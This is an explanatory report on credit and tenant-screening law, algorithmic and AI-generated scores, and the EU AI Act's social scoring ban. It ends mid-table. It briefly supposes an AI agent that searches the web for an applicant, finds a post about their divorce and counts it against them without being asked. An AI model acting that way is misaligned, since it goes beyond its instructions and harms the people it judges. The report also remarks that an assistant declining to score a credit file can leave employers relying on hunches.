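The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this area, says in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) that a consumer reporting agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This is a duty to take care, so an agency can make a mistake without breaking the law. Agencies generally have to remove most negative information from their reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten.

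Anyone who refuses a person, or offers them worse terms, because of a consumer report must send them an adverse action notice. The notice must include the name of the agency that supplied the report and instructions for getting a free copy and disputing it. Employers generally have to send a copy of the report before they make their decision final, so that the worker can point out errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else.

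When a person disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The rule on unverifiable information gives unusually strong protection because the person doesn't have to prove the entry false. It is much easier to apply to a claim such as "missed the March payment" than to "seems unreliable", since nobody could say what would verify the latter.

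### How well the protections work

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to measure how accurate credit files are. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes the main study. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports from all three national credit bureaus and dispute mistakes.

- 26% of participants found at least one error that could have affected their credit score.
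- 21% got at least one report changed after a dispute.
- 13% saw their score change as a result.
- 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

More than 40 years after Congress passed the accuracy rule, a large minority of files still contained errors. Disputes fixed many of them, and for about one person in 20 the correction was big enough that it could affect the price of a loan. The participants had expert help, so people who dispute errors alone may do worse. Participants also had little reason to report mistakes in their favour.

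The FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not ended as they wanted, and published the results in 2015. Of these, 37 now accepted that the information was right, and 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up their disputes.

A person whose dispute isn't resolved can sue. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report still showed a growing debt even though her card company had credited late fees and interest back to her account. She said that three agencies had not properly investigated her disputes. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case.

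The time limits on negative information in credit reports also have a measurable effect. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of bankruptcy, one that disappears from credit reports after seven years and one that disappears after ten. When the record disappeared, people's scores rose sharply and they borrowed more on cards and mortgages.

There is less evidence that notices work. They are necessary, because people can't dispute a report they have never heard of, but that doesn't show how many recipients read the notice, order the report and find a mistake. None of this evidence shows that the FCRA makes scores fair, either. The law's duties cover the file's accuracy and who can see it, and a lender can still make an unreasonable decision based on a correct file.

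### When does the seller of an AI-made report become a reporting agency?

Under the U.S. Code, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for fees or as a nonprofit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply consumer reports to third parties. The definition doesn't depend on whether a clerk or an AI model writes the report.

A landlord who reads applicants' posts and ranks them is fairly clearly not an agency, because the landlord doesn't supply reports to anyone else. A website that collects those posts, turns them into scores with a language model and sells the scores to landlords is very probably an agency.

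The FTC applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to online profiles in 2012, when the data company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges under the law. Spokeo had combined information from social networks and other sources into profiles and marketed them to recruiters. It said in its terms that it wasn't a reporting agency, but the FTC didn't accept this as a defence.

Another exception covers reports that contain only the report-maker's own dealings with a person, which are not consumer reports. A marketplace can therefore tell another company that a seller failed to deliver 12 orders without becoming a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB argued in 2024 that the exception doesn't cover algorithmic scores that draw on information beyond those dealings.

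It is difficult to tell when a software company counts as a consumer reporting agency. In 1997, FTC staff advised that a company selling a program for merging credit reports was not an agency, because the customer assembled the information. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB said that this advice no longer suited much of today's software, whose makers often host it, maintain it and use other customers' data to improve it. On that view, a developer could become an agency by collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm for employers. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so the answer now depends on the statute's wording, the older advice and the courts.

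Kistler and Bhaumik's lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", may give a clearer answer. They allege that Eightfold gathers information from social media and other outside sources, and that applicants get no chance to see or correct it. Eightfold's main legal argument is that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses applicant-provided information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Eightfold also says that it is a software company and doesn't compile files from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The case was still undecided at the start of October, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

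Eightfold's duties should depend largely on where its data comes from. If employers supply all of it, Eightfold looks more like a maker of complex spreadsheet software. If Eightfold adds information of its own, it is hard to see why it should have fewer duties than a background-check company whose employees do the same work.

General-purpose assistants are probably further from the definition. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) notes that courts have long focused on whether the provider intended its information for one of the purposes in the Act. A developer whose model mostly writes emails and code can say it had no such intention, but an operator that sells the same model for tenant screening can't. An agent that searches the web for information about a named applicant is a harder case than a chatbot that comments on a pasted letter, because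 the agent assembles the information as well as evaluating it.

In December 2024, the CFPB proposed a rule that would have settled part of this, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The rule defined "assembles or evaluates" to include assessing information or making a judgment about it, which is what an assistant does when someone asks for a ranking. It would also have covered information that the recipient used for an FCRA purpose, even if the supplier had never expected that use.

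However courts label a scoring product, these duties are a good test of it. If the seller can't say where a score came from, show it to the person scored, or correct it, the product lacks the protections that Congress thought necessary for files compiled by talking to neighbours.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

A lender can also discriminate while using accurate information. According to LexBlog, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or an applicant's use of their rights under consumer credit law.

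Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. "You didn't reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. With the scorecard, a lender that refused Ms Ortiz could easily tell her that she lost 13 points for using most of her card limit. A language model that reads a whole file and replies "6 out of 10" doesn't calculate that number from a table of points. It can write a plausible list of reasons on request, but these may not be what produced the 6.

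Regulation B also distinguishes statistical scoring systems from all others, which it calls "judgmental". A statistical system must use data about past borrowers, and the lender must validate it by accepted methods and re-test it periodically. A lender can include age directly as a predictor only in a statistical system, and even there it can't count old age against an applicant. An assistant's impression of a borrower would not meet this standard unless somebody had tested such impressions against real repayments.

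The biggest recent change concerns unintentional discrimination. Suppose a lender takes points off for part-time work. It applies the same rule to everyone, but it will refuse more women if more women work part-time. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which such a practice could break the law unless the lender could justify it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and stated that the ECOA doesn't recognise this kind of liability.

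The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). It adopted the rule as proposed, and the change took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued, arguing that the statute allows claims based on effects. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

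This matters especially for automated scores, because a model can pick up a stand-in for race from old data without anyone intending it to. A prejudiced loan officer may leave evidence of intent, such as a remark or an email, but with a model, comparing outcomes is often the only way to notice the problem. Lenders can still compare outcomes voluntarily, but the federal rule now gives them less reason to.

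### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

The changes to credit reporting have mostly affected guidance and enforcement, and left the FCRA's text unchanged. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, including the circular on scores for workers, one on explaining refusals based on complex algorithms, and another on investigating disputes. Lenders still have to give reasons for refusals, and credit reporting agencies still have to investigate disputes, because statutes impose those duties.

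Enforcement has weakened too. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB dropped six FCRA cases but kept one against Experian, one of the three national credit agencies, over its handling of disputes. Such cases can win compensation for consumers. In January 2025, in one of the last settlements before the change of administration, American Honda Finance agreed to pay $10.3 million to customers and a $2.5 million penalty after the CFPB found that it had reported inaccurate information about some borrowers over five years.

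In July 2025 a Texas court struck down a rule that would have removed most medical debt from credit reports, at the joint request of the CFPB and the industry groups suing it. In October the CFPB issued an interpretation that the FCRA broadly overrides state credit reporting laws. *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*, from the National Consumer Law Center, counts 15 states that ban medical debt from credit reports and points out that the interpretation doesn't directly affect their laws. Courts would have to decide whether the FCRA overrides them.

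When a report about them is wrong, Americans therefore have nearly the same legal rights as they did in 2024, but they depend more on lawyers and state officials to enforce those rights. Their protection against unintended discrimination in lending has shrunk in law as well as in practice.

### The European rules

European law covers personal data in general and gives people rights against automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can't make a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Under the common exceptions, the person can still ask for human review and contest the result.

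Credit agencies used to have an easy way around this. An agency could say that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could say that a human employee made the decision, even if that employee always followed the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA estimated how likely a person was to repay by grouping them with people who had similar characteristics. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

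The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI-generated tenant rankings. If its customers nearly always choose the top-ranked applicant, the company can't safely rely on the fact that a landlord formally makes the final decision.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her automatically. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to meaningful information about the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could help to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

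For Ms Ortiz, a good explanation might be that she would have scored 620 instead of 600 if she had been using 30% of her card limit. She can check this and act on it, while the logarithms would be no use to her.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess a borrower's ability to repay using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to collect no more than is necessary and proportionate. They can't use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, or take information from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for a human to explain and review it.

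The ban on social network data prevents lenders from using Predictim's method, even with the borrower's consent and proof that it predicts repayment. This will disadvantage a few people with little credit history if such data could have helped them. But friends and jokes are a poor basis for a loan decision, and borrowers who knew that lenders were reading their posts would have to be more careful online. The AI Act's ban on social scoring does not cover ordinary credit scoring that uses relevant financial data.

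The directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether borrowers get better decisions. The two judgments settled what people can demand, but they don't show how many people receive an explanation they can understand or how often a human reviewer changes the result.

### Credit checks in hiring

American employers have used credit reports, usually without the score, to screen job applicants. They reason that someone who handles money badly may be careless or tempted to steal, so they use information about borrowing to judge character at work.

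There is some evidence that people with low credit scores are more careless at work, but little that they are more likely to steal. Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012) compared employees' credit scores with personality tests and supervisors' ratings. People with higher scores tended to be more conscientious, do their tasks better and help more around the workplace, but they also tended to be less agreeable. Credit scores didn't predict workplace deviance, which includes theft and other misconduct. The study was small and could have missed a weak link, but it doesn't support the most common reason for running credit checks on employees. Bryan and Palmer (2012) found that credit histories predicted neither performance appraisals nor dismissals.

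Starting with Washington in 2007, several states restricted employer credit checks. Supporters expected the laws to break a cycle in which people lose a job, fall behind on bills and then can't get another job because of the bills. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that unemployed people in financial difficulty got work faster after the bans.

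The bans on employer credit checks also had less welcome effects. In *No More Credit Score*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020) found that employment rose in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but employers also began to ask for more education and experience. Young people and Black workers did relatively worse, though campaigners had expected the bans to help them. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson also found that the bans made it harder for Black jobseekers to find work. They argue that the remaining screening methods, such as interviews, were less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones, so losing the credit report hurt Black applicants more.

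Dobbie and colleagues found that when a bankruptcy disappeared from people's credit reports, they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings didn't change. Bad credit may therefore keep fewer people out of work than supporters of the bans feared, at least among people who went bankrupt years earlier.

The case for keeping credit reports out of most hiring is reasonable but weaker than it first looks. The reports are poor evidence of honesty at work, but employers who lose them don't necessarily switch to something better. The same problem arises when an assistant declines to score an applicant's credit file and the employer relies on a hunch from the interview instead. A work sample or a structured set of questions about the job would give the employer more relevant evidence.

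## Which social scoring does the law ban?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) forbids companies as well as governments from using AI to rate people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to worse treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. A city would very probably break the ban if it withdrew someone's benefits partly over late library books, but a bank would not break it by refusing a loan because the applicant had too much debt.

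The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the most detailed interpretation of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the social scoring ban, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

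### The conditions

The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people.
2. It does so over a certain period of time.
3. It uses their social behaviour, or personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment.
5. The treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

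Rankings and labels also count as scores under the law. "Classification" is broader than "evaluation" and can include sorting people by age or height without judging them. Scores for companies normally fall outside the ban. However, the European Commission says the ban can apply when a company's or school's score combines ratings of its employees or students and directly affects those people.

The ban also applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Language models meet this definition, but the most notorious kind of social credit might not. Meritown's points came from a fixed rulebook, so a clerk could have added them up in a spreadsheet. A European city that scored people the same way might fall outside the ban, though it would probably break other laws.

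The Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data should span a period. A single rating of behaviour in one very specific situation would not normally qualify. The Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where a system uses cameras and motion sensors to follow people over time and estimate who might abscond, which could qualify. It also wants authorities to look at all the circumstances, so that nobody can use a technicality to avoid the ban.

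The condition about data excludes very little. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address, health, type of car and "reliability". The distinction between known, inferred and predicted characteristics matters mainly because guesses are harder to check than facts.

The score must also lead to worse treatment, or be capable of leading to it, so an authority can act before a system has harmed anyone. An extra fraud inspection counts as worse treatment, even if the inspector finds nothing and the person loses no money. The ban can still apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it, which follows the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

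An ordinary credit score can meet all the conditions so far, and so can most other trustworthiness scores that somebody acts on. Whether a score is legal therefore depends mostly on where its data came from and how severe the consequences are.

### Human reviewers and rewards

Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system outside the ban. In the Commission's example, a public authority uses AI to assess people's trustworthiness and combines the result with an official's assessment of additional facts. The ban can still apply if the AI's score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the final decision.

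The Commission doesn't specify how important that is. A reasonable check is how often officials depart from the score and whether they have enough information to do so. The Dutch official who checked high-risk childcare claims saw no explanation of the scores, so their involvement would have been a weak defence.

Rewards can count too, because favouring some people means treating the others less favourably. The Commission's examples are priority for housing and places on employment programmes. But it accepts an online shop offering quicker refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, because everyone else can still use the standard process.

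This distinction would matter for a European version of Rongcheng's rewards-only scheme. A small discount on bike hire for people with high scores would probably be harmless. Moving them up the waiting list for social housing would be much harder to defend, because other people would have to wait longer.

### Unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment

The Commission's examples are easiest to understand in pairs:

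| Likely to break the ban | Likely to be outside it |
|---|---|
| A municipality scores residents on volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores | A lender scores applicants on income, expenses and debts |
| A life insurer uses unrelated spending data from a bank to refuse customers or charge them more | A car insurer charges a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding |
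| A welfare agency estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour or performance at work | A welfare agency estimates fraud risk from lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |

The municipality does badly on both tests, because library habits have little to do with most benefits and losing an income is an extreme penalty for returning a book late. The lender uses facts that are directly relevant to repayment.

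The car insurer and the life insurer both use a customer's behaviour to set a price. But speeding clearly affects the risk of a crash, and a driver whose tariff is based on driving data knows about the device and can slow down. The car insurer still has to keep any price increase in proportion to the extra risk. A bank's customer, however, has no reason to expect a life insurer to study their shopping.

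Treatment can be disproportionate even when some of the data is relevant. The Commission describes an agency that uses AI to look for children at risk and takes some of them from their families after minor failings, such as an occasional missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. A missed appointment might justify phoning the parents, but it doesn't come close to justifying a child's removal. The Commission gives another example that closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and treats that example as failing on both context and proportion.

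### Who decides that two contexts are unrelated?

There is no official list of related and unrelated contexts, so the company or public body makes the first judgment about whether contexts are related. If an authority then investigates, the organisations that supply and use the system have to show that their data is relevant and lawfully collected, and that the treatment is proportionate. This rule helps the person with the low score, who rarely knows enough to prove the opposite.

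The Commission asks whether the data has an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the score, and notes that unrelated uses usually go against people's reasonable expectations. It is less clear whether a statistical correlation, such as the one between customers' devices and repayment at the German online shop, counts as a connection. If prediction were enough to make two contexts related, the context test would hardly ever apply to a score that predicted accurately. An insurer would have little reason to use spending data that predicted nothing, so the life insurance example suggests that prediction isn't enough.

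The Commission's examples aren't entirely consistent. It accepts using data from refugee camps, such as whether people followed the rules there, in decisions about resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. But it considers people's performance at work irrelevant to benefit fraud, and it is hard to see why their conduct in a camp should be any more relevant to a job.

Amnesty International argued that Denmark's system for detecting benefit fraud probably fell under the ban. The Danish authority disagreed but didn't explain why, according to Computer Weekly. Amnesty said the authority had refused it full access to the code and data. The guidelines treat relevant benefit records differently from a spouse's nationality, so outsiders can't apply them without knowing which data the system uses.

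Either side in a borderline case could cite the guidelines. The Commission describes the social scoring ban as broad but says authorities should interpret all the Act's bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

### How far does a lawful purpose help?

The Act's preamble states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. The Commission adds that the national law must comply with EU law, the data must come from a related context and the treatment must be proportionate. Without these conditions, the exemption could be read as letting a government legalise any scoring scheme by passing a law to authorise it. The conditions are nearly the same as the tests in the ban itself, so the exemption does little to protect a badly designed scheme from the ban.

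Businesses in sectors with detailed rules can more easily show that their data is relevant. A lender that follows the Consumer Credit Directive, for example, has good evidence of this. Someone selling a score for "overall trustworthiness" can't easily make the same argument, because the score has no specific purpose.

A score that the ban doesn't cover can still be illegal under other laws. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from collecting data for one purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Dutch tax authority system that recorded suspicions of fraud from several sources. The Dutch data protection authority found the system unlawful because it had no legal basis and its purpose was too vague. The Commission says scoring by businesses can also break discrimination law or the rules on unfair treatment of consumers.

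### Does a single answer from an assistant count?

If a shop owner pastes one angry email into an assistant and asks whether the customer seems honest, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply, because this is a single rating of a single event.

The landlord with six applicants also asks only once, but the applicants' posts may go back ten years. If the test is whether the data spans a period of time, asking only once doesn't exempt the landlord. The posts also come from the applicants' social lives, and whoever ranks last is likely to lose the chance of a home. On this reading, the landlord's request could meet every condition of the ban. A court might decide that the law is aimed at organised scoring, but the landlord would be taking a real risk.

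The other requests look safer. The babysitter's references concern childcare, which is what the parent is hiring for, so the contexts match. The marketplace's score uses orders, refunds and complaints to detect fraud on the same site. The Commission accepts this kind of fraud check if the data is objectively relevant and the consequences are proportionate, so delaying a payment after several complaints would be easier to justify than a permanent suspension. The manager's ranking is harder to classify. The messages come from work, but punishing someone for grumbling about the boss could still be disproportionate.

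### Duties of developers, businesses and users

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The developer of an assistant is a provider, and so is an operator that sells a tenant-screening product built on somebody else's model. The landlords who use the product are deployers.

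People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from deployers' duties, so the parent has none. A landlord probably has them, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. When a manager uses an assistant as part of the job, the employer is normally the deployer.

A deployer is responsible for its own use of the system, including misuse the provider didn't foresee. An employer therefore can't defend a banned use on the grounds that the assistant complied with the request. The provider has a separate duty. According to the Commission, it should not release a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or be used in one. It should also build in feasible and proportionate safeguards and exclude banned practices in its terms of use.

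These duties are difficult to apply to an assistant, because a developer can't tell from six social media links whether the user is choosing a tenant or a podcast guest. For some other bans, such as the one on inferring workers' emotions, the Commission accepts that developers may have to rely mainly on terms of use and instructions. It doesn't include social scoring among those bans, although developers face much the same problem with it.

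Lawmakers were clearer when they added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks this ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, restricting its use and detecting abuse.

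The Act contains no such test for social scoring, but a similar one would be sensible. A developer would find it hard to defend an assistant that ranked any list of names by trustworthiness with no safeguards. The developer would have a much better argument if the assistant declined obvious cases but believed a user who lied about the purpose.

Agents make it harder to assign responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, product makers and deployers each know. It also finds that the Act deals poorly with agents that work across people's personal and professional lives. For example, a landlord might ask an agent to "check out" an applicant, and the agent might find a blog post about the applicant's divorce and count it against them, without the landlord having asked for this or the developer knowing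 about the search.

### Enforcement so far

Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Anyone who thinks a system breaks the rules, including people it has not rated, can complain to the authorities.

The 2026 amendments clarified who handles which cases. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other users. A case about an assistant's general willingness to rank people could therefore go to the AI Office, while a case about one landlord's use of the assistant would go to a national authority.

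Authorities have been able to enforce the social scoring ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement action under it. In May 2025, Denmark became the first EU country to pass a law setting up its AI Act supervisors, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since announced the end of its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

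The Commission gained separate powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The first test of enforcement did not involve rating people, judging by Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

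Older laws have had more visible effects. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI under human rights law. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a risk-profiling model, and the country's data protection authority said the agency had no current plans to resume using it, according to Computer Weekly.

The lack of cases under the AI Act could mean that the ban has deterred people, or that the authorities haven't looked very hard. Complaints are an unreliable guide, because people who don't know an AI system has rated them have no reason to complain.

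### High-risk systems and the new timetable

Many scores that the Act doesn't ban are in its "high-risk" category. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The category also covers tools for managing workers and for deciding who gets public benefits. Ranking tenants for a private landlord isn't on the list of high-risk uses, though a credit score for a tenant could be.

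Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and oversee the system, and some will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties could help address problems that the ban doesn't cover, such as a hiring score that uses only relevant data but is wrong half the time.

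The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Some systems will have even longer to comply. A company that lawfully starts selling a CV-sorting product before the duties apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is an unfortunate incentive for software that evaluates people.

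A general-purpose assistant isn't automatically high-risk, because that depends on what the provider intends the system to do. But a business that turns an assistant into a CV-sorting tool may take on the provider's duties, since it has changed the system's purpose. Until December 2027, an employer who does this has to obey the social scoring ban, the GDPR and employment law, but not the high-risk requirements.

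### Bans outside the EU

Texas has a narrower ban. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, shares much of the EU's language about unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment, but its social scoring rule applies only to government bodies, and only when they intend to calculate or assign a social score. The ban therefore doesn't cover a Texas landlord who ranks applicants by their posts, although a company that sells such rankings may have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

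The Texan rule is broader in some ways. It doesn't require the evaluation to take place over a period of time, and it also covers social scores that could lead to a violation of someone's constitutional or other legal rights. A city that scored people for attending protests could break the rule on the second ground alone.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states of the UN agency, including China, adopted it. The recommendation isn't binding, and it doesn't define social scoring, so a government can support it and still deny that its own system counts.

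## When does tenant screening become a judgment of character?

American landlords almost always screen applicants, often by buying a report from one of roughly 2,000 tenant screening companies. According to NCLC's *Digital Denials*, these reports usually contain eviction filings, criminal records and credit history, often with a score or recommendation. Screening becomes a judgment of character when someone uses these records to decide what sort of person the applicant is.

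### What the landlord needs to know

Lohmann's *Issue #161*, from a property management newsletter, describes bad tenants as those who damage the property, don't pay the rent or end up evicted. These are legitimate worries. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) notes that landlords who evict someone for not paying seldom recover the lost rent, and the property stands empty until a new tenant moves in. An owner who relies on the rent from a single flat to pay its mortgage could be in financial trouble within months. It makes sense to check whether applicants can afford the rent and have paid their rent elsewhere.

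It is less clear which facts predict a good tenant. Lohmann thinks nobody knows, however confident landlords and property managers sound. The most obvious evidence is a history of paying rent, but the consumer reporting system has this for only 1.7% to 2.3% of US renters, according to industry estimates cited by the CFPB, which published two studies of tenant screening in 2022. Screening companies therefore use records that lenders and courts created for other purposes instead.

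### From a name to a refusal

A screening company first has to work out which records belong to the applicant. The CFPB found that landlords reject applicants because of information about someone else. In 2021 it said that matching records by name alone is illegal under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

The credit file shows whether the applicant repays lenders, which is related to paying rent but not the same. Someone short of money may pay the landlord first and the card company late, and so look like a worse tenant than they are.

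Eviction records are especially easy to misread, because a landlord who files for eviction has only opened a case. Some landlords don't want the tenant to leave and file only to pressure them to pay overdue rent. In Washington, DC, only 5.5% of the evictions that landlords filed in 2018 went ahead, according to figures cited by So.

A case against TransUnion, one of the national credit agencies, gives an idea of what can go wrong. In October 2023 the FTC and the CFPB announced that TransUnion and its tenant screening subsidiary would pay $15 million, including $11 million for consumers. According to their complaint, the subsidiary:

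- reported that a landlord had filed for eviction without adding that the court had dismissed the case;
- listed developments in one case separately, so that the tenant seemed to have several evictions;
- labelled the money a landlord claimed as "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it;
- included cases that courts had sealed.

The subsidiary bought its eviction records from LexisNexis and didn't tell many renters where the records came from, which made it harder for them to correct a mistake at its source. TransUnion admitted no wrongdoing, according to PYMNTS's *TransUnion Faces Allegations of Violations of Fair Credit Reporting Act*, but it told WTOP that it had changed how it reports evictions.

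Criminal records have a similar weakness. Many of the sample reports that So examined treated an arrest, a charge and a sentence as a single event. Of 123,594 felony arrests in New York in 2019, only 18.9% led to final convictions.

The company may then combine everything into a score or recommendation. Almost two thirds of the 400 Californian landlords in TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. A landlord who sees that a court case was dismissed can ignore it, but a "high risk" label doesn't show that a dismissed case is the reason. NCLC's *What States Can Do* (2025) says there is no evidence that these scores are predictive. Some companies may have tested theirs privately, but a landlord who hasn't seen the results has little reason to rely on the score.

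A refused applicant should get an adverse action notice. The CFPB found that many landlords don't send these consistently, so some applicants never find out that a report contributed to the refusal.

The CFPB's work doesn't establish how common errors are. It analysed more than 24,000 complaints, including over 16,000 about incorrect information and another 4,500 about trouble getting errors fixed, but people with accurate reports have little reason to complain. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems with Tenant Background Checks* (2022) points out that the CFPB's market study drew largely on lawsuits, enforcement actions and companies' marketing. A study like the FTC's study of credit files would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

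### 95 false positives

Even if every record were correct, screening would still lead to many wrong refusals. Suppose 1,000 people apply for flats and 50 of them would seriously default on the rent. A screen that catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would flag 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly. About 70% of the 135 people flagged would be false positives.

The screen is still useful to the landlord. About 30% of the flagged applicants would default, compared with about 1% of everyone else. If a default costs $8,000, the expected loss is roughly $2,400 on a flagged applicant and $90 on any other. A landlord with several applicants will naturally choose someone without a flag.

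Landlords who buy tenant screening reports from the same company get the same mistakes, so an honest applicant can be wrongly flagged by all of them. If each landlord's screen wrongly flagged 1 in 10 honest applicants independently, the chance of three wrong flags in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Most renters also pay application fees, so repeated rejections can become expensive. Some renters told the CFPB that they had tried to correct a report and then found the same bad information on a later one.

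The landlord can do better by treating the flag as a reason to ask questions. Suppose flagged applicants can send proof, such as a court's dismissal order or a year of rent receipts, and this clears 60 of the 95 false positives along with 8 of the 40 people who would default. The landlord would take on a little more risk, and 60 more people would have a fair chance of a home. Even then, about half of the 67 people still flagged would be false positives.

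### How landlords read the reports

To test whether landlords use the details in a report, So recruited 209 people online who said they were landlords and asked each to decide whether to accept 25 fictional applicants. Some reports showed only that a record existed, some gave the full details, and some showed a risk score of low, mid or high, with the details behind a link. The mid score covered arrests, minor convictions, and eviction cases that had no outcome or had ended in dismissal or settlement. The high score covered eviction orders, felonies and sex offences.

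So reports the results as odds. Converted into percentages, the acceptance rates were:

| Format of the report | No record (low) | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record noted, no details | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Full details, no score | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| Risk score, details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |

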